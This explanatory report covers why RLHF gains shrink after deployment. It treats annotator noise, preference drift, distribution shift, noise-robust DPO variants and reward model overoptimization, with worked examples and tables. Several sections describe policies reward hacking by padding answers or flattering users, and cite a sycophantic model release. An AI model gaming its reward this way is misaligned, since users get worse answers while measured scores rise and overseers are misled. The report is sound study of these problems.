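# Why alignment gains from RLHF decay in production: annotator noise, reward hacking and distribution shift

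## What is RLHF, and how can its gains decay if the model does not change?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and later on summarizing text. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the model with RLHF.

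Developers report the benefit of RLHF as a gain, meaning how much better people find the tuned model's answers than those of the model before tuning. That gain can shrink after launch even though the model stays the same. Until someone replaces a deployed model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, it will answer a given prompt with the same probabilities next year as today. So something other than the model must have changed, or the gain was never as large as it looked. Telling these apart requires knowing how the model was trained and defining the gain exactly.

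### From one prompt to a tuned model

After its first stage of training, on text from the internet, a language model only continues the text it is given. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026 revision), Lambert (2025) prompts an untuned Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about Florida's governor, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training (all the training after that first stage), answers in two sentences and stops.

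Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people. The result is called the reference model, and later gains are measured against it. OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern, and ChatGPT followed its recipe closely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the final tuning.

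One example prompt, again from Lambert, is "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." Developers sample two answers from the reference model. Answer A is warm, calling the stress normal and suggesting one quick practice run and then rest. Answer B bluntly tells the user to go through the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. An annotator, the person who supplies the label, picks A. This produces one record of preference data, which contains the prompt, both answers and the annotator's choice, but not why the annotator preferred A or by how much.

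The reward model learns from many thousands of such records. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r, for any answer to any prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the scores are 1.3 for A and 0.5 for B (the numbers in all the worked examples here are invented). The gap of 0.8 gives A a 69% chance of winning under the formula. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over all the pairs. This pair contributes a loss of 0.37 because the annotator chose A. If the annotator had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the scores more strongly in the opposite direction.

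The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding ten to both scores changes no probability, so a reward has no natural zero. The formula also does not distinguish hesitation from disagreement. If 69% of labels favor A, the best-fitting gap is 0.8, whether every annotator wavers between the two answers or a firm minority of 31% wants the blunt answer every time.

In the last step the language model, now called the policy, produces answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No annotator looks at these answers. To keep the policy from running off after whatever scores well, developers subtract a penalty:

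training reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the reference model's probability for it. The average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

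The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If A and B are the only possible answers and the reference model gives each half the time, this policy gives A 69% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.2. A weak penalty therefore turns the annotators' mild preference for A into near-certainty.

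The penalty exists because the reward model is only reliable near the answers it has seen. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains that the reward model learns from the untuned policy's answers, and tuning then moves the policy away from them, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike its training data. Researchers call its score the proxy reward. The gold reward represents what people really want, but it can't be measured directly, so experiments use a substitute. Wolf and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators, then trained proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters on its choices. This substitute can be measured, but it reflects a model's preferences instead of people's. If training continues long enough, the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward falls, which is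 called overoptimization.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The general formula behind the best policy in the two-answer example can be solved for the reward, which equals β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When this is substituted into the Bradley-Terry formula, the prompt term cancels, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The result is a loss on the policy itself, which falls when the chosen answer gains probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the rejected one does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a simple cross-entropy loss, and according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the KL constraint remains implicit through the reference model in the formula. DPO takes less compute and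 is easier to run, but it does not avoid the problems in this report. It still learns from wrong labels, and the 2023 paper left open how the method generalizes to unfamiliar inputs and what overoptimization looks like in it.

### What a 2026 model trains on

For many comparisons, developers now ask a language model instead of a person. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, an early version of this approach, a model chooses between two answers based on a written principle. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Bias is harder to average away because the same mistake recurs throughout the data.

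A rubric is a checklist that a model uses to grade answers to one prompt. Lambert reprints one for a request to suggest artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its criteria include exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and a sense of intrigue. Almost anyone could check the number of artifacts, but intrigue is a matter of taste. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the model that does the checking.

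Answers in mathematics and code can be checked more reliably, by comparing them with a known answer or running the program. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) favors automatic checks where they exist, because they are cheaper and less subjective, and rubrics for tasks that depend on partial credit, safety or the quality of an explanation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining both kinds of reward beat using either alone.

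Some developers train separate specialist models, then have one final model learn from all of them. Lambert counts nine specialists used to train Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

A current model has no single proxy reward, and it is hard to say which part of its improvement came from human preferences. The parts probably decay at different rates, since the right tone for answering someone who is panicking might change over time but the right answer to an arithmetic problem will not. Most research on decay uses the older, simpler pipeline, with one reward model and one round of tuning, so its numbers apply only loosely to models trained on a mixture of rewards.

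### Writing the gain down

The best-known figure for RLHF's gains at launch is InstructGPT's. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers compare answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time, and to a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning 73% of the time. The last comparison comes closest to isolating what preference tuning added, and it shows a smaller gain than the first.

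A win rate like this describes one batch of prompts, judged by one group of people, at one time. To talk about decay, the definition has to include time. Let the gain at time t be the average, over the requests then arriving, of the tuned model's gold reward minus the reference model's:

G(t) = Σₓ Dₜ(x) · [ gₜ(x, πₜ) − gₜ(x, π₀) ]

Dₜ(x) is the share of requests at time t that are of kind x. The function gₜ gives the average gold reward that a model's answers to x would earn by the standards of users at that time. πₜ is the policy in service, and π₀ is the fixed reference model. Only the three terms with a subscript t can change over time.

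Suppose a product gets only two kinds of request, help with writing and factual questions, and RLHF improved the model's writing help far more than its factual answers.

| What changed since launch | Share of writing requests | Gain on writing | Gain on facts | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| The mix of requests | 40% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| What users want from writing help | 80% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
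| The policy, through an update | 80% | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.74 |
| The policy and the mix together | 40% | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.22 |

**The mix of requests.** In the second row, people ask more often for things that tuning did little to improve, though the answer to any given prompt is no worse than before. Real traffic can be lopsided. In InstructGPT's mix, 46% of the prompts asked the model to generate text, 12% were open questions and 8% were chat. Those prompts came from the Playground, OpenAI's page for trying models out, and included no data from customers running the model in their own products. The measured mix therefore probably differed somewhat from the real one on the first day.

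**What users want.** The answers people prefer for the same prompts can change over time, which is called preference drift. In the example of the panicking speaker, suppose the reward model was right at launch that answer A was worth 0.8 more than answer B. The policy tuned with β = 0.2 gives A 98% of the time, against the reference model's 50%, for a gain of about 0.39 on that prompt. If users tire of sympathy and come to prefer the blunt answer by the same margin, the gain becomes −0.39. The tuned model is then worse than the untuned one on that prompt, even though its weights have not changed. Stronger tuning toward a preference makes the loss larger when that preference reverses. The gently tuned policy, with β = 1, would only have gone from 0.15 to −0.15.

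If users come to expect more of every answer and rate both models lower by the same amount, the two reductions cancel and G(t) does not change, though complaints may still rise. Falling satisfaction alone is therefore poor evidence that the gain from tuning has shrunk.

**The policy** changes only when the developer changes what is in service. The last two rows of the table show why updates are easy to misjudge. On the launch mix, the update lowers the gain by 0.02, which most tests would miss. On the mix that users have since moved to, it lowers the gain from 0.48 to 0.22.

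**The launch measurement.** The fourth way a gain can shrink is that the developer overstated it at launch and use reveals its true size. The formula doesn't include this case, because G(t) itself does not change. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on post-training, gives two examples. In April 2024, researchers reported a 7-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model. The result did not hold up against the leading models in real use, because the judge was a poor stand-in for the gold reward. A year later, Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick with a second-place rank on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous answers. That rank came from an experimental version that gave long, emoji-filled answers and that users never received. When the site ranked the released Maverick, it landed far down the list.

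### Where noise, hacking and shift come in

The word "decay" covers all of these cases, but it is slightly misleading because it suggests a steady loss. A change in requests or tastes can look like that. An update causes a sudden change, up or down, on a particular date. If the gains were overstated at launch, later results disappoint even though nothing was lost. A chart of falling user ratings could reflect all of these at once, and annotator noise, reward hacking and distribution shift enter at different points.

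Annotator noise reduces the gain from RLHF before launch, because incorrect labels narrow the gaps between the reward model's scores or reverse some of them. The policy therefore starts with a smaller gain than clean labels would have given it. Once the weights are fixed, the labels have no further effect until the developer retrains. In the repeated version of RLHF that Wolf and colleagues study, every round samples new answers from the latest policy, collects new labels on them and fits a new reward model. A model supplies the labels in their simulation, but human annotators would add new noise in each round.

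Reward hacking, or behavior that scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure, also develops only during training. The policy learns that length or flattery raises its score because a reward model is scoring its attempts. A frozen model gets no such scores, so it can keep using the exploits it has but cannot learn new ones. New exploits come with updates, as in April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. Users may still take a while to notice an old exploit. Padding that impressed a labeler comparing two answers may annoy a user reading the fiftieth, and from outside this looks the same as a change in taste.

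Of the three causes, only distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives, can reduce the gains of an unchanged model. It occurs when the mix of requests changes. Preference drift, a change in users' standards, can have the same effect. The obvious remedy is to collect new preferences on current requests and tune the model again. Ouyang and colleagues noted in 2022 that these steps can be repeated indefinitely. However, each repeat introduces new labels with their own errors and gives the policy another chance to exploit a reward model.

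## How inconsistent are annotators, and what does that cost the model?

Most published estimates of the share of wrong preference labels fall between 20% and 40%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects such figures from earlier work. Crowd workers comparing chatbot answers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions, had noise rates of 19% to 37%. Language models used as annotators had similar rates, with 22% on summaries of Reddit posts, around 30% on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF) and 41% on a dataset from Meta. Rates for trained reward models ranged from 21% to 37%.

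Some estimates fall well outside that range. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy pairs at 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset), 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, which takes its preferences from Reddit votes. The two high figures are hard to interpret as rates of random error. If 48% of SHP's labels were random flips, a perfect judge would match only 52% of them, yet Gao and colleagues list a reward model that matched about 74%. Likewise, if 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were random flips, a perfect judge would match only 61%, but a language model matched about 70%. A noise rate depends on what counts as a correct label, and these estimates evidently use different standards.

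### What 73% agreement means

Often the standard of truth is just another fallible person. Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, which is near the middle of the range for the MT-Bench crowd workers. If each of them errs independently with probability e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Setting this to 0.73 gives an e of about 0.16. So if two people are equally fallible, 27% disagreement means each is wrong about 16% of the time. One person's error rate would be 27% only if the other were always right. For equally fallible people, disagreement of 20 to 40% would mean error rates of 11 to 28%.

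This assumes that every pair has a right answer and that annotators miss it independently. Without those assumptions, very different groups of annotators can produce the same 73% agreement. For example, 84% of annotators might always prefer warm answers and 16% always prefer blunt ones, with nobody making a mistake. Or they might all agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest because they have no preference.

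Extra labels help only when annotators disagree because of error. They don't change a firm minority preference, and they can't reveal a preference that nobody has. Asking the same person again is one way to tell these cases apart. Someone with an unusual but firm taste will repeat the answer, while someone who slipped or guessed often won't. Guesses should also cluster on particular pairs, while slips should be spread more evenly.

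### Asking the same person twice

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for annotators who had in effect answered the same question twice. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts.

Two near-identical prompts rated by the same person counted as an inconsistent pair if their scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, roughly one standard deviation of the annotators' own score shifts. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, so a few careless people can't account for the inconsistency.

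The PRISM figures probably overstate the problem, though. The pairs were matched by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same answer. In the rest, the annotator scored two different answers, which may have deserved different scores. When Ghafouri and colleagues also required that the same model had written both answers, they were left with 44 cases in which one person gave identical content scores at least 15 points apart, and 35 points apart on average. These cases don't give a failure rate, because the count leaves out repeats scored less than 15 points apart.

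They then sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. In 25 of them (57%), they judged that the annotator had no preference to report. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 14 cases (32%), the annotator seemed to have built a preference on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 once and 54 another time, and a reader could fairly see it as balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like misreading, including a score of 47 for an answer that just repeated the prompt. The remaining case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

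The researchers sort inconsistencies largely by content. They count a large swing in ratings of a greeting as an absent preference because they see nothing in a greeting to prefer. Their finding that all inconsistencies on generic content were absent preferences is therefore close to true by definition. A careless slip on the rating scale would look the same, though they note that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

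The wording test in PluriHarms is cleaner. It used three pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request to override a reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

Two of these pairs had similar shares of inconsistent annotators, but the average rating shifted in only one. On a question about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of annotators changed their ratings by more than 30 points between wordings, but the changes cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. On the reactor question, 24% changed their ratings that much, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Hiring more annotators would make the estimate for the app question more precise, but it would not remove the 15-point shift that the change of wording causes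 on the reactor question.

### How much does filtering annotators change?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. However, their appendix suggests smaller effects.

The study measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random groups of the same annotator's ratings. It then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm rating exceeded 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to add the two (28 of 150 prompts), so filtering out the less consistent annotators would by itself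 change the majority on about 11%.

The two halves differ by 13 points, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.5 points.

The measure also counts variation across different prompts within a theme as inconsistency, so someone who carefully separates mild questions about self-harm from severe ones can look less consistent than someone who rates them all 95. This may partly explain why stricter annotators appeared more consistent (inconsistency and mean harm rating had a correlation of −0.65). PluriHarms also deliberately includes prompts that people disagree about, where a vote of five flips most easily.

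Even 11% is a lot for a safety label, because it means the majority label on about one in nine contested prompts depends on which annotators are kept. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators produces a better reward model.

### When disagreement is information

Removing an annotator's labels makes more sense when they are mistakes than when the annotator wants something different. In *PluriHarms*, traits such as education and past experience of toxic content, together with the content of the prompt, explained systematic disagreement about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits explained almost none of an annotator's inconsistency. So a person's background helps predict what they will prefer but not how consistently they will report it, which suggests that disagreement is not all noise.

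Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that the usual pipeline discards good answers. For example, the date of Malaysia's independence could be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Both answers are defensible, but a pipeline that picks a single winner may teach the model to avoid one of them. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not, with three answers per prompt and three people judging each. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support.

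The 79% alone can't distinguish plural values from lenient guessing. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The argument for plural values therefore has to rest on the reasons participants wrote down, which in the cases Chua and colleagues describe reflect coherent local, practical or cultural points of view.

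A national youth survey they cite is more persuasive, because its answers differ by ethnicity and region in a way that random clicking wouldn't produce. Young Malaysians split 49% to 48% between keeping privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% favored the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favored equal treatment.

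If annotators disagree because their preferences differ, a developer who treats the disagreement as noise will misjudge the gain from tuning. Suppose 69% of users want the warm answer to the panicking speaker and 31% want the blunt one. A policy that gives the warm answer 98% of the time suits the majority but immediately leaves the minority worse off than before tuning. If the minority's share of users later grows, the average gain falls, even though no user has changed their mind.

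### Do annotators' own standards change over months?

The best-known evidence comes from political surveys. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Converse, in which people who were asked the same questions months apart often gave essentially random answers on several political issues. This instability is different from preference drift, in which the crowd's average answer moves. If everyone wavers around the same average, next year's batch of labels will look much like this year's.

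To detect drift in annotators' standards in RLHF, the same annotators would have to relabel the same pairs after some months. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items or dates needed to measure this stability, since the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Neither Converse's work nor the absence of evidence therefore proves whether annotators' standards drift or hold steady.

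The missing data would not cost much to collect. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. For a thorough check, they suggest having the same annotators redo 20 to 30% of the items after one or two weeks. A team worried about drift would have to wait much longer before repeating some of those items.

### The price of a flipped label

The cost of random errors, at least, has a simple formula. Let p be the probability that an annotator prefers answer A before any mistakes, and suppose a share η of labels then flips at random. The probability that the recorded label favors A becomes

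p′ = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p)

and rearranging gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½)

Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels doesn't change which answer has the majority, but it shrinks the margin. At 20% noise the margin is 0.6 times its size without noise, and at 40% it is 0.2 times. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *ROPO* that the preference probabilities of an ideally trained DPO policy shrink by the same factor.

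A smaller margin takes more labels to see. The random error in an observed percentage falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)². This comes to 2.8 times as many labels at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. A bound from Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, leads to the same rule. They showed that the error of a policy trained with their corrected loss is at most of order

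(1/(1 − 2η)) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. Keeping this constant as η rises requires n to grow by the square of the first factor. The proof covers log-linear policies, which are much simpler than a full language model, and a bound only limits how bad things can get. As a rule of thumb it still seems sound.

The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which answer A is worth 0.8 more than B and the penalty coefficient β is 0.2. The last three columns assume unlimited labels, so they show only the effect of the smaller margin.

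| Labels flipped | Labels needed | Learned score gap | How often the policy gives A | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1× | 0.80 | 98% | 0.39 |
| 10% | 1.6× | 0.63 | 96% | 0.37 |
| 20% | 2.8× | 0.46 | 91% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 6.3× | 0.31 | 82% | 0.26 |
| 40% | 25× | 0.15 | 68% | 0.15 |
| 45% | 100× | 0.08 | 59% | 0.08 |

The gain falls slowly at first because tuning exaggerates preferences. With a weak penalty, a gap of 0.46 is enough to make the policy give A nine times out of ten, so the missing 0.34 hardly matters. Once the gap is small, shrinking it further directly reduces how often the policy gives A.

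A developer with unlimited labels could undo the loss by weakening the penalty. At 20% noise, lowering β from 0.2 to about 0.12 would bring A back to 98%. With limited labels this is risky, because a weaker penalty also exaggerates any mistakes that remain in the learned scores.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

Experiments show the same general curve. Gao and colleagues tuned a T5-Large model, which at 770 million parameters is tiny by 2026 standards, on summarizing Reddit posts and on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For each prompt, the untuned model generated eight answers, grouped into four pairs. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on real preferences, served as the gold reward model. The researchers corrupted its choices between the paired answers at rates from 5% to 50% and tuned the small model on them with DPO. They then used the gold model to measure how often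 the tuned answers beat the untuned ones. They repeated each experiment five to ten times.

Each extra 10 points of noise lowered the tuned model's win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Even at 45% noise, the tuned model won more than half its comparisons, and only completely random labels made it worse than the untuned model. Papers that cite this work, including *ROPO*, sometimes quote only the steep drop at high noise, which makes ordinary noise levels sound more harmful than they were in the experiment.

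Results for larger models are less consistent. Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in two datasets and tuned Mistral-7B on them with DPO. Its win rate fell from 90.6% to 82.7% on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat prompts, and from 63.0% to 49.6% on Reddit summaries. The same procedure lowered Llama-2-7B's win rate on the summaries from 56.8% to 35.2%. GPT-4 judged all the comparisons, and the opponents differed between the two tasks, so the drops are more informative than the win rates themselves.

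Reward models can also tolerate a fair amount of noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.804 on RewardBench with a quarter of its training labels arbitrary, close to its score with the original labels. With half the labels arbitrary it scored 0.757, and with all of them arbitrary it scored 0.532, about what guessing would give. An arbitrary label in a two-way choice is still right about half the time, so making half the labels arbitrary corresponds to flipping roughly 25% of them.

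These experiments mostly add noise to data that already contained some, so the "clean" baselines included wrong labels and the noisy conditions had more errors than their stated noise rates suggest. For example, flipping 40% of the labels in a dataset where 25% were already wrong leaves 45% wrong.

Longer training can also make the model worse. On the Reddit summaries with 20% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate under DPO fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three, probably because the policy first learns the broad pattern in the labels and then starts to memorize individual mistakes.

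### Errors that annotators share

The errors discussed so far are independent from one pair to the next. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds: uniformly random flips, flips that are more likely when two answers are close in quality, and flips caused by random error in the scores. They found no significant difference between the three at the same noise rate, and concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But none of the three makes annotators err in the same direction, so the conclusion doesn't extend to a shared bias.

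Suppose annotators always choose the longer answer, and the longer answer is worse in 20% of pairs. The overall noise rate is 20%, as in the table, but every label on those pairs is wrong, so η there is 1 and the factor (1 − 2η) is −1. The reward model learns to prefer the worse answer on those pairs, and more labels would only make it more confident. Agreement between annotators, the usual quality check, would be 100%.

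The reactor question in PluriHarms is a mild real example, since changing its wording moved the whole average. A more serious example is a shared preference for answers that agree with the reader, which encourages sycophancy. AI labelers are especially prone to this kind of error because their mistakes tend to be consistent.

Some recent papers test label errors that aren't random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flips labels by answer length in one experiment on Pythia-2.8B, so that shorter answers look better. Its method gives less weight to pairs whose apparent preference could easily change if the policy changed slightly. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who picks the most damaging labels to flip but can flip only a limited number, a limit that doesn't apply to accidental bias. Its defense trims pairs from the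 training loss, with guarantees that again hold only for log-linear policies.

### Training around bad labels

Like the reward model's loss, ordinary DPO gives the most weight in training to pairs whose label contradicts the current scores. If the policy scores A 0.8 higher than B, a label favoring A gets a weight of 0.31, while a mistaken label favoring B gets 0.69, more than twice as much.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues corrected for flips with a method called rDPO, which combines the loss for the label as given with the loss for its reverse:

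corrected loss = [(1 − η) · loss(as given) − η · loss(reversed)] / (1 − 2η)

Averaged over random label flips, this loss equals the one clean labels would have produced. The correction removes the shrinkage, but dividing by (1 − 2η) also magnifies chance fluctuations, so developers still need extra labels. They also have to guess or tune the noise rate.

Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, gives less weight to pairs that strongly contradict the policy. It also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and replaces some of them with new pairs in which a fresh answer from the policy counts as the loser. The table shows win rates for Mistral-7B on the Reddit summaries. Conservative DPO (cDPO) is a simpler remedy that treats each label as probably, rather than certainly, right.

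| Method | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| cDPO | 59.4% | 56.6% | 49.4% |
| rDPO | 62.4% | 54.4% | 52.6% |
| ROPO | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |

ROPO leads by 16 points even with no labels flipped. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset already contained many errors. That may be right, but ROPO also trains on new answers that the other methods don't use, so better noise handling can't explain the whole lead. The UltraFeedback results are easier to interpret because ROPO and DPO start within half a point of each other. With 40% of labels flipped, ROPO leads by 5 points, and the reweighted loss alone accounts for 3.7 of them.

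*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposed Dr. DPO, which gives more weight to pairs whose label already fits the policy. With 40% of labels flipped, a Pythia-2.8B model trained this way picked the preferred answer in 58.8% of test pairs, against 55.2% for DPO. Its GPT-4-judged win rate was 61.7%, against 49.0% for DPO. But with no labels flipped, Dr. DPO's win rate was only 56.7%. Corrupting 40% of the data shouldn't improve a model, so these win rates are probably unreliable by several points. The accuracy figures do change in the expected direction.

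Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a newer loss in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They argue that ROPO and Dr. DPO are only partly noise-tolerant and that rDPO requires the exact noise rate. Their loss needs only an upper limit on that rate, and they prove that the optimum stays correct if the data is cleaner than assumed. They report that their loss outperformed the earlier methods across several datasets. The theory assumes that every pair has one answer that everyone would prefer if they made no mistakes.

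That assumption brings back the problem of real disagreement. Liang and colleagues proved that the noise-tolerant part of ROPO's loss, if optimized fully, gives the majority's answer a preference probability of 100%, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. Random flips don't affect this result because they don't change which side has the majority, but the result also doesn't reflect the size of the minority. Liang and colleagues keep some of the ordinary DPO loss partly to avoid discriminating against minorities.

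Soft labels preserve how divided the annotators were. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces the single choice with a share of votes, p̂, and multiplies the policy's score gap by (2p̂ − 1). The multiplier is 0.9 for a 95% vote, 0.1 for a 55% vote, and zero for a tie. In the experiments, a language model supplied the vote shares. Policies trained on them gave better answers than policies trained on binary labels, especially where most votes were only moderately one-sided. With human annotators, the method would need several votes per pair, and a 55% vote could still mean either that annotators were generally unsure or that two groups firmly disagreed.

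Filtering out low-confidence pairs is the simplest remedy, and it works when errors are concentrated in pairs of responses that are close in quality. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs with a confidence above 0.8. This removed more than half the data but still improved the result for the two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs. It didn't help with uniformly random flips. The confidence scores came from the gold reward model, which a real team doesn't have, so these results are probably optimistic. A stronger KL penalty and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) generally didn't help and sometimes made results worse.

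### Can noise make a gain shrink after launch?

Annotator noise can't directly reduce a deployed model's gain, because labels have no effect once the weights are fixed. But noise can leave the gain uneven across types of request, and the average gain will then fall if users send more of the types where it is small.

If a reward model simply took a majority vote for each kind of request, and 30% of labels were flipped at random, the vote would favor the wrong response 2% of the time for a kind of request with 25 labels and 16% of the time for one with only five. Real reward models generalize between similar requests, so the difference is smaller in practice. But common requests dominate the average at launch, and label noise has had the best chance to cancel out on those requests. If users move toward rarer requests, the gain can fall because of label errors that were already in the training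 data.

Retraining is the other route, if the new labels come from a less careful or less suitable group of annotators.

Random noise also makes the measured gain too small. If the judges at launch flip 20% of their choices at random, a true win rate of 80% shows up as 68%. A bias that the judges share with the training annotators makes the measured gain too large. If both groups favor long answers, the model learns to write them and the judges count the extra length as improvement. Users who don't share that preference get less than the measured gain from the start.

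## Why does training harder on a reward model end up making answers worse?

Even with perfect labels, a reward model would score some answers incorrectly, because its training data contains only a tiny share of the answers a language model can write. Light tuning mostly favors answers whose high scores are accurate. As tuning continues, a growing share of the score gain comes from answers whose scores are too high, and eventually the answers get worse while the score keeps rising.

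### How selection picks out errors

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and selecting for high scores selects for both. Suppose the answers to a prompt vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error of the same size to each. If a developer samples 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, its score will be about 3.5 above average. Only half of that comes from higher quality, and the rest is error, even though the errors average out to zero over all possible answers.

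Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the share of the score that reflects quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

This share stays the same however hard the developer selects. The real gain is smaller than the gain in score, but it keeps growing. Answers can get worse only if the reward model's errors change as training changes the policy.

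Answer length is their example of how this can happen. Suppose the reference model's answers run from 100 to 200 words (the numbers here are invented), and within that range longer answers are better because they explain more. The reward model learns to add 0.63 points for every extra 100 words. Actual quality rises more slowly as answers get longer, peaks at 400 words, and then falls as the extra words become padding. On answers of 100 to 200 words, the reward model is never off by more than 0.03. It would therefore pass any test on answers like those in its training data, but tuning makes the answers longer.

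| Answer length | True gain over a 100-word answer | Reward model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 400 words | 1.13 | 1.88 |
| 600 words | 0.63 | 3.13 |
| 700 words | 0.00 | 3.75 |

At 700 words the answer is no better than a 100-word one, yet it gets the highest score in the table.

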